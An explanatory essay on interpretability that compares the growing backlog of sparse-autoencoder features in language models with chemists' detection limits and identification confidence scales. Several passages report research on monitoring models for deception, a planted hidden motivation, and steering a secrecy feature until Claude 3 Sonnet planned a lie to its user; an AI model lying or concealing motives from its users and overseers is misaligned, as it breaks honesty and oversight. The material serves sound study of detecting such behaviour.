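# When interpretability can detect far more internal features than anyone can assess

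## Millions of features and few assessments: the background

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained model, whereas most other testing examines only the model's outputs. Researchers can now use its tools to detect millions of internal *features* in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Many of these features match something a person would recognise, such as a city, a type of programming error or flattery, but almost none have been tested for their bearing on safety. Food and chemical regulators faced a similar gap in the twentieth century, when laboratory instruments began to detect ever smaller traces of substances whose effects nobody had studied. The regulators tried several rules for coping with it, and whether those rules carry over to language models is an open question.

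### Why neurons do not match concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers reworks that list step by step until the model can predict the next token from it. The numbers at each step are the model's internal activity. Many of them come from neurons, simple units that add up weighted inputs and pass on a result.

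In image-recognition models, some neurons each stand for one thing. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) describes a car-detecting neuron that relied on wheel-detecting neurons active just below the car. Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude. When his colleagues there studied language models, they could interpret a few neurons immediately, but most of the rest were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts". Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Each may be active for several unrelated things, so an observer learns very little from seeing one active.

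The usual explanation is superposition. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) says that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it cannot give each concept its own neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) bases the idea on two hypotheses. The first is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of internal activity, meaning a pattern across all the numbers that make up that activity. The second is that a network fits in more directions than the space has dimensions by placing them almost at right angles to each other.

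A small example shows how a model can represent more concepts than it has perpendicular directions. Suppose its internal activity consists of only two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow on a flat page. Only two directions on the page can be at right angles, so there is room for two concepts if each gets its own perpendicular direction. Now suppose three concepts, A, B and C, are represented by arrows of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart. If a text is about A alone, the activity is A's arrow. Measuring how far it points along each direction gives 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. Setting the negative readings to zero leaves only A, which is correct. If the text involves A and B together, their arrows add up to one that points between them, and the readings become 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two concepts are still detected, but at half their true strength. Packing in extra concepts therefore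 reduces accuracy when concepts occur together. The loss is small if each stretch of text involves only a few of the many concepts represented. Real models also use lists of thousands of numbers, which allow far more nearly perpendicular directions than a page does.

Templeton and colleagues found this theory useful in practice but acknowledged that it remains little tested. They did check whether the features simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features, no neuron in any earlier layer correlated with the feature above 0.3.

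A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that a tool has identified, and it often corresponds to a recognisable concept. Its *activation* is how strongly it is present at a given point in a text. Templeton and colleagues found the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on mentions of the bridge in English, Russian, Greek and several other languages, and on photographs of it, although the tool that found it had worked only from text.

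### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The tool was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Researchers run a great deal of text through the model and record the internal activity for each token at some chosen place. The SAE's encoder turns each recorded list into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original list from those few non-zero entries. In simpler symbols than Templeton and colleagues use, the rebuilt version is

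$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{c} + a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + a_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's internal activity for one token, a list of $D$ numbers, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The set of features is called the dictionary, and $F$ is the number of features in it. Feature $i$ has a direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, also a list of $D$ numbers, and $a_i$ is the amount of that feature in this token. The offset $\mathbf{c}$ is the same for every token. So the SAE approximates $\mathbf{x}$ by starting from $\mathbf{c}$ and adding each feature's direction in proportion to its amount.

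The amounts come from the encoder:

$$a_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + k_i)$$

The weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ measure how far $\mathbf{x}$ points in the feature's direction, and $k_i$ raises or lowers that value. ReLU then takes the larger of the result and zero, so negative values become zero, as in the toy case above.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

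$$\text{loss} = \text{mean of}\;\Big(|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2 + \lambda\,\big(a_1|\mathbf{d}_1| + \dots + a_F|\mathbf{d}_F|\big)\Big)$$

The mean runs over all the recorded activity. The term $|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}|^2$ is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The sum after it adds up the amounts of all the features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, $|\mathbf{d}_i|$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this penalty weighs against accuracy. Without the penalty, the SAE could use small amounts of thousands of features for every token, which would reconstruct the activity well without explaining it. Multiplying by length prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking every amount and lengthening every direction to compensate, which would not increase sparsity.

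The penalty is known to push the non-zero amounts below their true values. Later SAEs mostly handle sparsity differently. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, use an activation function called JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any amount below it to zero. Their loss penalizes the number of active features instead of their total amount.

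None of these formulas includes a term for meaning or safety. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy plus sparsity is only a proxy for their goal of finding features that people can interpret. Afterwards, another model usually writes each feature's *label*, a short description of what the feature seems to stand for, based on the texts on which the feature is active. Whether the model itself uses the feature's direction is a separate question.

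### The dictionaries of 2024 and their successors

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had extracted features from a single-layer version of the transformer, the standard type of language model. It was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Eight months later, the same group showed that it did by training three SAEs of different sizes on internal activity from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

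| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Review time at ten minutes per live feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.03 million | 86 person-years |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million | 227 person-years |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million | 980 person-years |

In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the internal activity. So a few hundred features out of millions accounted for most of the variation between tokens, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

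"Dead" features are those that were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues regarded them mainly as a fault of the training procedure that later work might reduce. But a working feature for something that appears once in a hundred million tokens would usually count as dead too, so the counts of live features may be somewhat low. They are still a better guide than the full dictionary size, which includes the dead features. Amodei uses the full size when he speaks of finding over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

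Even the largest dictionary was far from complete. The model could list every London borough on request, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that extracting every feature from every layer with the methods available then would take much more computing power than training the model had. Amodei guesses that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

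Lindsey and colleagues built what appears to be the largest dictionary published in 2025, with 30 million features across all layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model of October 2024. The dictionary comes from a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the computation a model's neurons carry out instead of the activity at one spot. The team used it to trace how the model reached particular answers, and they got what they considered satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

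Since then, growth has come more from wider coverage of layers and models than from single huge dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2024) set the pattern with Gemma Scope, a public collection of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, for two small open models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, and its widest dictionaries have about a million features each. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope*, with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 features for every layer of seven models. Multiplying layers by dictionary sizes gives about 37 million features, but some layers have more than one dictionary. Counting only the widest for each layer leaves about 23 million. Almost none of these features are dead.

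SAEs remain in use, and not only for research papers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), notes from its interpretability team, call them a "valuable tool" for characterising safety-relevant behaviour. The team usually starts with a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly, looks for the important features active in it, and can then use those features to monitor other transcripts. The Qwen team used features to classify toxic text in several languages, to generate safety training data, and to stop models from switching to Chinese partway through an English answer.

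In May 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that turns a model's internal activity directly into readable prose. Its reason was that SAE outputs are still complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which a human or automated investigator had to discover a motivation that researchers had planted in a model.

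The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% without it. But the method generates hundreds of tokens for every piece of internal activity it reads, so running it on every token of a long transcript takes too much computation. Its descriptions also sometimes include made-up details. Because it generates a new description each time instead of building a fixed dictionary, investigators can use it without relying on the existing lists of features, but it doesn't shorten those lists.

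### The size of the backlog

An *unassessed feature* is one that a tool has detected, and perhaps labelled, but that nobody has tested for any effect on safety. Templeton and colleagues wrote that their SAEs contain "too many features to inspect exhaustively". Their largest dictionary has 11.7 million live features and covers only one layer of one model. Spending ten minutes on each feature would take about 1.96 million hours, or some 980 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people at the time, so the job would have occupied all of them for more than 54 years.

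Ten minutes per feature is an assumption, and it is generous only for a first look. That is roughly enough time to read the twenty texts on which a feature is most active and write down a guess. Testing what the feature does takes longer. The usual method is *steering*, in which researchers artificially raise or lower a feature and watch how the model's behaviour changes. He and colleagues used it to study refusal in two small Qwen models. In each model, they chose one feature that was active when the model declined a harmful request, raised it, and measured refusals on three sets of prompts, with a randomly chosen feature as a control. In the larger model, on one of those sets, refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 68.5% to 95%. Refusals of safe prompts also rose, from about 3% to 52%. A label such as "refusal" would not have revealed that side effect. The experiment covered only one chosen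 feature per model, and the smaller model's collection alone holds well over a million features. If each test took one hour, testing every feature in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take nearly 5,900 person-years.

The real burden is probably lighter. Many features track only syntax or particular tokens. Anthropic calls these "boring", and a reviewer could approve them quickly. At one minute per feature, the total would fall from 980 person-years to 98. Features also come in related groups. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to eleven finer ones in the largest, and one assessment might cover all eleven, although someone would have to show that they behave alike. Software can also do some of the reading.

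The total could also be higher. If a model really contains Amodei's billion concepts, assessing a full dictionary of them at ten minutes each would take about 83,000 person-years. Assessors may also have to repeat the work for each new model, since an SAE describes one layer of one model. Studying only the features active in one conversation doesn't help much. At 300 active features per token, a thousand-token transcript has up to 300,000 feature activations to review, and Anthropic's team reports thousands to millions even for short transcripts.

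Under any plausible estimate, the backlog of unassessed features is too large for people to clear by hand. Somebody has to decide which features to assess and on what grounds to skip the others.

### Residues, hazards and vanishing zeros

Food chemistry has settled terms for this kind of problem. A *residue* is whatever remains in food from a substance used to produce or package it. If a grower sprays an orchard against fungus, for example, an apple might reach the shop with a tenth of a milligram of the spray per kilogram of fruit. The *hazard* of the spray is its capacity to cause harm under some conditions. A farm worker who swallowed a mouthful of the concentrate might fall seriously ill. *Exposure* is how much of the spray reaches those it could harm, and how often. For someone who eats one 200-gram apple a day, that is 0.02 milligrams daily. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of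 harm, given both hazard and exposure, so the same spray can pose a grave risk to the worker and a negligible one to the person eating the apple.

The *detection limit* is the smallest amount that a method can reliably tell apart from nothing. It is a property of the laboratory's method rather than of the apple. A laboratory with a limit of one part per million (one milligram per kilogram) will miss the residue on this apple, and one with a limit a thousand times lower will detect it easily, but the risk to the person eating the apple is the same in both cases.

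Detection limits fell very fast in the twentieth century. A columnist in the trade magazine Food Engineering remembers learning as a student that most chemical methods worked in parts per million. Parts per billion followed, then parts per trillion, a trend the columnist sums up as "zero is vanishing". In October 1984 the lawyer Peter Hutt told the centennial meeting of the Association of Official Analytical Chemists that methods existed "at the level of parts per quadrillion, and perhaps lower", a billion times finer than parts per million. A four-gram sugar cube dissolved in four tonnes of water, about a small tank truck's load, gives a concentration of one part per million. The same cube would have to be dissolved in four cubic kilometres of water to give one part per quadrillion.

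In the printed version of the address, *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation*, Hutt (1985) argues that this kind of progress has driven food law for two thousand years. Governments have banned fraud since Roman times and unwholesome food since at least 1266, but their ability to detect violations has changed. In the first century, Pliny the Elder relied on smell, colour, weight, taste and fire. In the 1850s Arthur Hassall examined English groceries under a microscope, and Parliament passed three new statutes against adulteration between 1860 and 1875. On this account, better instruments tend to lead to new rules, though Hutt was flattering an audience of analytical chemists and had every reason to emphasise their work.

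Hutt welcomed falling detection limits and thought the public could cope with what they revealed. The revelations had sometimes been painful, as when people learned that low levels of known carcinogens occur throughout the food supply and that the US Food and Drug Administration would have to set acceptable levels for them. The discomfort was greatest where the law attached consequences to a substance's mere presence, as the Delaney Clause of 1958 did for cancer-causing food additives. Hutt also thought chemists had a duty to explain their findings to the public as well as report the figures.

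Hutt also complained that chemists who could measure parts per quadrillion were in some respects no better than their predecessors in 1900 at detecting watered-down fruit juice or adulterated meat. Sensitivity had improved where the methods were good, which was not always where the problems were. Templeton and colleagues found a similar slant in their dictionaries. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it occurred in the training text. Common chemical elements nearly always had one, while obscure elements did not. A rare concept can be dangerous, and nothing in the method makes it more likely to be found.

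That dependence is regular enough to work as a detection limit. In each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. That frequency is about one part per million for the smallest dictionary and about 85 parts per billion for the largest. A dictionary that reached one part per billion would need around a billion live features. The comparison with chemistry is imperfect, because these figures measure how often a word occurs in a body of text, while a chemist's figures measure how much of a substance is in a sample. A concept without its own feature may also be present in the model as a combination of broader features. But in both fields, a more sensitive instrument detects more without changing what is being examined.

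The two cases differ in ways that could invalidate the comparison. A chemist can usually identify a residue and measure its amount, and toxicologists have established ways to find out what a given dose does. A feature is a direction with a tentative label, and there is no agreed way to measure its dose. Residues are also unwanted, whereas most features are working parts of the model, so a model without a feature for deception might understand novels poorly without being any more honest.

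The regulator and the interpretability researcher do share a practical problem. Their instruments find far more than anyone can study, so each has to decide whether to act on every unstudied finding, disregard those below some threshold, or rank them and start at the top.

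## Whether a detected feature is really there

Anyone who reports that an SAE has found a deception feature in a model is claiming that the SAE has picked up a real pattern instead of noise, that the pattern corresponds to deception, and that the model uses the pattern when it produces text. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a feature can pass a test of one and fail a test of another. Chemists have studied detection and identification for decades, so their methods are a good place to start.

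### How chemists decide that something is there

A laboratory that tests apples for a fungicide also tests blanks, which are samples without the fungicide. Readings on blanks vary because of factors such as electrical noise and impurities in the solvents, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how widely they scatter around their average. The laboratory has to choose how far above that average a reading must be to count as a detection. Lowering this threshold produces more false positives, in which clean apples fail the test, but fewer false negatives, in which sprayed apples pass.

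Chemists long used the phrase "detection limit" for several different answers to this problem. In a 1968 paper, Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), applied eight common ways of calculating the limit to a single measurement of radioactivity. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, a short history of the paper.

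Currie replaced the recipes with two separate quantities:

$$L_C = 1.645\,\sigma \qquad\qquad L_D = L_C + 1.645\,\sigma = 3.29\,\sigma$$

$L_C$ is the decision level, which Currie called the critical level. If blank readings follow a bell curve, 5% of them lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so a laboratory that reports every reading above $L_C$ raises a false alarm on 5% of blanks. $L_D$ is the detection limit, the true amount that the laboratory misses only 5% of the time. Readings on a sample containing exactly that amount scatter around $L_D$, and 5% of them fall below $L_C$.

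Both formulas assume that the laboratory knows the blank average precisely and that weak samples scatter as much as blanks do. A laboratory that measures one fresh blank alongside each sample has to allow for the scatter of both readings, which multiplies the two levels by √2, to 2.33σ and 4.65σ. Measuring an amount to within about 10% requires a level of roughly 10σ when the blank average is known precisely.

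In Currie's test case, the detector registered 20 background counts a minute for ten minutes, or 200 in all. The standard deviation of a random count is about its square root, here 14. With a well-known background, the decision level is therefore 23 counts above 200. The detection limit is about 49 counts above 200, including a small correction for the source's own randomness. Since the detector counted only one decay in ten, the weakest source it could reliably detect had about 49 decays a minute.

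Confusing the two levels leads to missed detections, because if a sample's true amount is exactly at the decision level, half its readings will fall below it. Many chemists used to set both levels at three standard deviations, which kept false positives near 0.1% but missed half of all samples containing exactly the advertised limit. For the same reason, "not detected" never proves that a substance is absent. False positives also add up. A laboratory that screened a clean apple for 400 pesticides, with a 5% false positive rate for each test, would expect 20 detections.

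Bzik (2019), in *Detecting the Detection Limit*, describes detection limits as still highly controversial in practice, partly because regulators, instrument makers, contract laboratories and regulated companies each want something different from them.

### How chemists identify what they detect

Laboratories can identify a substance most easily when they are looking for it specifically. In untargeted mass spectrometry, chemists instead record everything the instrument picks up and try to identify it afterwards. They call these signals "features", a term interpretability researchers also use. A chemical feature is typically a particular mass that emerges from the separating equipment at a particular time.

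*Identifying small molecules via high resolution mass spectrometry* (Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues, 2014) introduced a scale for reporting how sure a chemist is about such a signal, from Level 5, the weakest, to Level 1. At Level 5 the chemist has only an exact mass of interest. Level 4 requires a single molecular formula, which gives the atoms but not their arrangement. At Level 3 there are one or more candidate structures, and at Level 2 the evidence leaves exactly one. Level 1 requires a match with a reference standard, a sample of the pure substance measured by the same method.

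Boatman, Chappel and colleagues (2025), in *Updated Guidance for Communicating PFAS Identification Confidence with Ion Mobility Spectrometry*, adapted the scale for PFAS, a large family of fluorinated industrial chemicals. In their example, a feature's size, measured by how it drifts through a gas, is 200.1 square ångströms. Two substances in the reference library share its mass and timing, and their sizes are 199.7 and 200.0. Separating them would take an instrument with a resolving power above 660, and the one in the example has 50. The closer match is therefore not enough to identify the feature, and both names should be reported, at Level 3.

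Boatman and colleagues reviewed 38 untargeted PFAS studies from 2023 and found that 12 gave no confidence levels. Others assigned Level 2 to structures while noting that alternatives remained possible. Boatman and colleagues think analysts tend to overstate their confidence because a lower level looks like worse work. They also point out that thousands of features in an environmental sample may not deserve even Level 5, since nothing marks them as interesting.

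Food regulators require stricter identification where they can. *Machine Learning–Enhanced LC–HRMS Workflows for Suspect and Nontargeted Screening of Pesticide Residues* equates the identification rules in official pesticide guidelines with Level 1. But many substances that migrate into food from packaging have no reference standards, and *Identifying Food Packaging Migrants* puts the highest achievable confidence for these at Level 2. A regulator may therefore have to deal with a substance that nobody can identify as confidently as the rules require for a pesticide.

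### Applying the same tests to an SAE

An SAE has something like a decision level, since it sets any activation below a threshold to zero. But the threshold is set during training to balance accurate reconstruction against sparsity, so its false positive rate is unknown. Researchers can estimate it by using texts that lack the concept as blanks. Another kind of blank is a model with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any feature an SAE finds in it must come from the text, the model's basic design or the SAE itself.

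The conventional 5% false-positive rate would be useless for features that detect rare concepts. If a concept occurs once in a million tokens and its feature is wrongly active on 5% of the rest, there will be about 50,000 false detections for every true one. Such a feature needs a false-positive rate far lower than food laboratories accept.

The noise is also harder to summarise, because much of it comes from other features whose directions overlap with the one being read. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features as the product of their overlap, how often they are active together, and how strongly. If two pairs overlap equally, and one is active together on 10% of tokens and the other on only 0.1%, but 100 times as strongly, their average interaction is the same. A single σ can't describe the noise from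 both pairs, and almost any small sample would miss the second pair's interaction.

One problem in identifying features is *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, as happened with Claude 3 Sonnet's San Francisco feature. Splitting makes it hard to say how many features there are, but the narrower features' labels can all be correct.

*Feature absorption* is worse for anyone who relies on labels. Suppose a model represents "city" and "Paris" by two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present whenever a text mentions Paris. An SAE with one feature for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on such a text. If its Paris feature instead pointed along the sum of the two directions, that feature alone would reconstruct the activity equally well, with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. This change also reduces the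 penalty in an SAE that penalises the number of active features, because one feature replaces two. Training therefore favours a city feature that is active on Lima and Leeds but not on Paris.

A reviewer who read the texts that most activate that feature would label it "cities" and have no reason to suspect the gap. A monitor built on a general fraud feature could likewise miss any kind of fraud that has its own feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, who found absorption in SAEs for real language models and could not remove it by changing the dictionary's size or sparsity.

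### Features in the right place that are never active

Researchers often test an SAE by checking whether it contains a direction close to one they already know. They measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They usually ignore its sign. Bal tested whether features that pass this check also do what their closeness to the known direction suggests.

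Bal used a toy model that had to compress 32 known concepts into lists of eight numbers. The model kept 22 concepts and dropped ten. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the model's activity and audited two of them, one that allowed four active features at a time and worked well, and one that allowed thirteen and worked badly. For each of the 22 concepts, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction, presented the concept alone 500 times, and checked whether that feature was ever active.

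In the good SAE, each of the 22 concepts matched a feature with a cosine similarity above the usual threshold of 0.90, but two of those features were never active, despite similarities above 0.999. In the bad SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features (77%) were never active. Bal's abstract wrongly describes that 77% as a share of features that had passed the threshold. Only one of the 17 had passed it, so most were poor matches to begin with.

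Bal later retrained everything from the same recipe, with tighter control over the order of arithmetic, which should have affected only rounding. But this time 18 of the 22 concepts passed the threshold in the bad SAE, compared with two or three before, and three of the 18 matching features were never active. The good SAE again had two failures out of 22. These systems are tiny, so the rates may not carry over to a language model.

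Costa and Tolooshams cite three other studies in which repeated SAE runs produced different dictionaries. A feature found in one run may therefore have no close counterpart in the next, which is only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

The good SAE's two failures arose because the toy model had stored some concepts in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one feature for each line, and because activations cannot be negative, that feature was active for only one concept in the pair. A comparison that ignores the sign counts the feature as a match for both concepts. Keeping the sign would have shown that the SAE had no usable detector for the other concept.

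Bal calls these features causally inert, but that is true only of removing them. Removal has no effect because the feature was never active, whereas forcing it in the reverse direction raised the missing concept's output far more than it changed anything else. Someone could therefore use the feature for steering even though monitoring it would detect nothing. Bal concludes that researchers should validate a feature separately for each use.

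The same audit on a real model produced weaker evidence. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts and looked for matches in a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The true directions in GPT-2 Small are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between prompts with and without the concept, and lowered the pass mark to 0.5. Seven concepts passed. One of their seven features was never active, but seven is too small a sample to estimate how often that happens.

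Removing a matched feature that passed changed its own concept's characteristic words only 1.63 times as much as those of the other concepts, at the median. The figure for the toy model's good SAE was 134, though the two tests measure different outputs. One feature in the GPT-2 dictionary was also the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal could not tell whether the feature is really related to all eight or whether the estimated directions were poor.

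### What a dictionary leaves out

A model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no single feature for it. The concept may be too rare for the dictionary to capture, or it may be spread over several features. Sometimes the model does lack the concept, as with the ten concepts that Bal's toy model dropped.

Templeton and colleagues report the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature. Half of the concepts at that frequency are missed, which is the miss rate at Currie's decision level. Currie's detection limit, with a miss rate of 5%, would lie at a higher frequency, so the reported figures are too low to serve as detection limits.

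Reconstruction scores do not reveal these gaps. A concept could be hidden in whatever the dictionary leaves unexplained, and even an SAE that explained 99% of the variance could miss many concepts. A concept that appears once in a million tokens contributes roughly a millionth of the total variance, so including it would barely reduce the training loss.

An SAE can also understate the strength of features that are present. Bal measured this in an SAE trained with the older sparsity penalty. Recalculating the strengths of the active features, without changing which ones were active, raised those strengths by 22.5% on average and removed 91% of the reconstruction error. This bias would cause a monitor with a fixed alarm level to miss cases. An SAE that instead caps the number of active features showed no such shift.

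Chemists check for misses by adding known substances to a sample and seeing whether the method finds them. *Exploring non-target screening variability in unsupervised multivariate time trend analysis* reports such a test with eight added compounds, in which one of five programs missed three. The search for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet was a similar test, because the model was known to have the concepts. Anyone who wants to treat a failure to find a bioweapons feature as reassuring should first run the same check on comparable concepts that the model is known to have.

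### A confidence scale for features

The chemists' scale can be adapted to SAE features, with one important change at the top.

| Level | Chemical feature | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An exact mass of interest | Active on some texts, with no clear common thread |
| 4 | One molecular formula | The texts share a subject, but no specific label fits |
| 3 | One or more candidate structures | One or more specific labels fit the texts with the strongest activations |
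| 2 | Exactly one probable structure | One label predicts where the feature is active and silent on new texts, and rival labels fail |
| 1 | A match with a reference standard | Level 2, and removing the feature changes how the model handles the concept far more than it changes anything else |

A level applies to a feature together with its label, since the same feature may deserve a high level under one label and a low one under another. Level 2 requires checking where the feature is inactive as well as where it is active, because absorption would otherwise go unnoticed. Level 1 tests a feature by removing it, because the claim is that the model relies on it. Forcing the feature to an unusual value would not establish this, since that can change the output even if the model never uses the feature that way.

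Two features from Llama 3.1, an open model made by Meta, show how the scale works. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined features from public SAEs for the eight-billion-parameter version. Feature 9463 in layer 18 is labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on coffee passages in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose steadily across four groups of sentences, which ranged from subjects such as quantum physics to cappuccino. Steering shifted the model's answers towards or away from coffee, as expected from the label.

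That is enough for a provisional Level 2. The feature did not activate on "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema", so the label is probably a little too broad. The published tests do not measure how much removing the feature disturbs unrelated concepts, which Level 1 requires.

Feature 30028 in layer 29 is labelled "references to coffee", but it is also active on "coffin". A reviewer reading only labels would miss this and take the feature for a near-duplicate. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". That rules out Level 2 for the existing label. "Words beginning with *coff*" would be a better label, since it fits the reported results and qualifies for Level 3. Testing it on "coffer" and "scoff" would be a sensible next step. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so these two cases can't be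 used to estimate how common such mislabelling is.

Chemists can often buy a pure sample of a substance as a reference standard and measure it on the same instrument. Interpretability researchers have no such standard for a language model's concept of coffee, and they know the true directions only in toy models. The removal test at Level 1 is a substitute, but it shows only that the model depends on a direction, not that the direction matches the concept exactly.

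Unlike a residue, which is in the apple whatever instrument the laboratory owns, a feature depends partly on the dictionary. Chemical features can also depend on software. In the comparison with the eight added compounds, the five programs extracted between 166 and 1,315 features from the same 53 samples. The program that extracted the most had counted some compounds again with a sodium ion attached. A chemist can resolve such a disagreement by working out which signals come from the same molecule. But when one dictionary has one San Francisco feature and another has eleven, there may be no correct number.

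A feature's confidence level should therefore be listed with the model, layer and dictionary in which researchers found the feature, and with whether separately trained dictionaries contain a close match. Bal recommends repeating the causal tests whenever someone retrains the SAE. Under that rule, a Level 1 feature would lose its rating after each retraining until someone tested it again.

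## What would make a feature hazardous

A feature can be real, correctly labelled and regularly used by the model without mattering for safety. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is among the best documented and is harmless. Features that do deserve attention are usually called "safety-relevant", but the term is broad. Templeton and colleagues used it for features "plausibly connected" to ways AI systems may cause harm, and features for much of what a language model has learned about people would qualify.

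The food regulators' term "hazard" is more useful. By analogy, a feature is hazardous if changing its activation can make a harmful behaviour more likely in some situation. The change may be a decrease, because some features suppress harmful behaviour. In this respect features are more like nutrients than residues, since people can get ill from too little iron as well as too much.

Under this definition, the deciding evidence is a causal effect on harmful behaviour, but causal experiments are slow. Researchers therefore also rely on signs that are quicker to check, mainly an alarming label or strong activation in dangerous situations. These signs are useful only if they predict what happens when someone changes the feature. Some researchers would also like to understand the feature's role in a larger mechanism.

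### Alarming labels

Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model needs to know about lies to follow the plot of *Othello* or recognise a scam email, and a deception feature with an accurate label is evidence of that knowledge. If the model lies when someone increases the feature's activation, that is evidence that it is capable of lying. To show that the model actually lies, a researcher would have to catch it contradicting information it has in ordinary use.

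The team did show in a few cases that the model was capable of harmful behavior. Raising a secrecy feature to five times its highest observed activation led the model to plan a lie to the user, and raising an "unsafe code" feature by the same factor led it to write a buffer overflow, a classic security flaw. Neither result means the model would do these things without this intervention. The team had expected to find such features because the training text contains many descriptions of betrayal, sycophancy and killer robots, and they did not think the features' existence alone should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

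A feature with an alarming label can help a model refuse harmful requests. Researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for instructions on making methamphetamine and looked for the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its reply. They found a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. Removing it because of those texts might have weakened the refusal.

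### Strong activation

A feature's activity in a dangerous situation is some evidence of exposure but little evidence of hazard, since the feature may be active only because the subject has come up.

Templeton and colleagues showed that how strongly a feature activates can be a poor guide to its effect. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence naming the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. To answer "Sacramento", the model had to connect Bryant to Los Angeles, Los Angeles to California, and California to its capital. Features for all these steps were active, but not strongly. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th, and a feature for Los Angeles 162nd.

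The team measured each feature's effect by *ablation*, which means setting the feature to zero at one point in the text, running the rest of the model again and seeing how the output changes. Here the output was the gap between the model's scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany", the likeliest wrong answer. Ablation needs a separate run for every feature at every position, so researchers often begin with a cheaper estimate called *attribution*:

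$$\text{attribution of feature } i = a_i \times (\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

As before, $a_i$ is the feature's activation and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its direction. The gradient $\mathbf{g}$ measures how much the score gap changes for a tiny change in each number of the internal activity, and one backward pass through the model computes it for all features at once. The product $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's leverage, the change in the gap per unit of activation. A feature with an activation of 20 and a leverage of 0.01 has an attribution of $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$, while one with an activation of 4 and a leverage of 0.5 has an attribution of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$.

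This resembles the way chemists divide risk into hazard and exposure. A feature's leverage corresponds to hazard and its activation to exposure. Risk is the product of the two, so a list sorted by activation alone ignores leverage.

In the Bryant example, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the highest attribution. Attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8 in the team's case studies. The team called the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts attribution and ablation mostly found features for the wording of the question or the answer.

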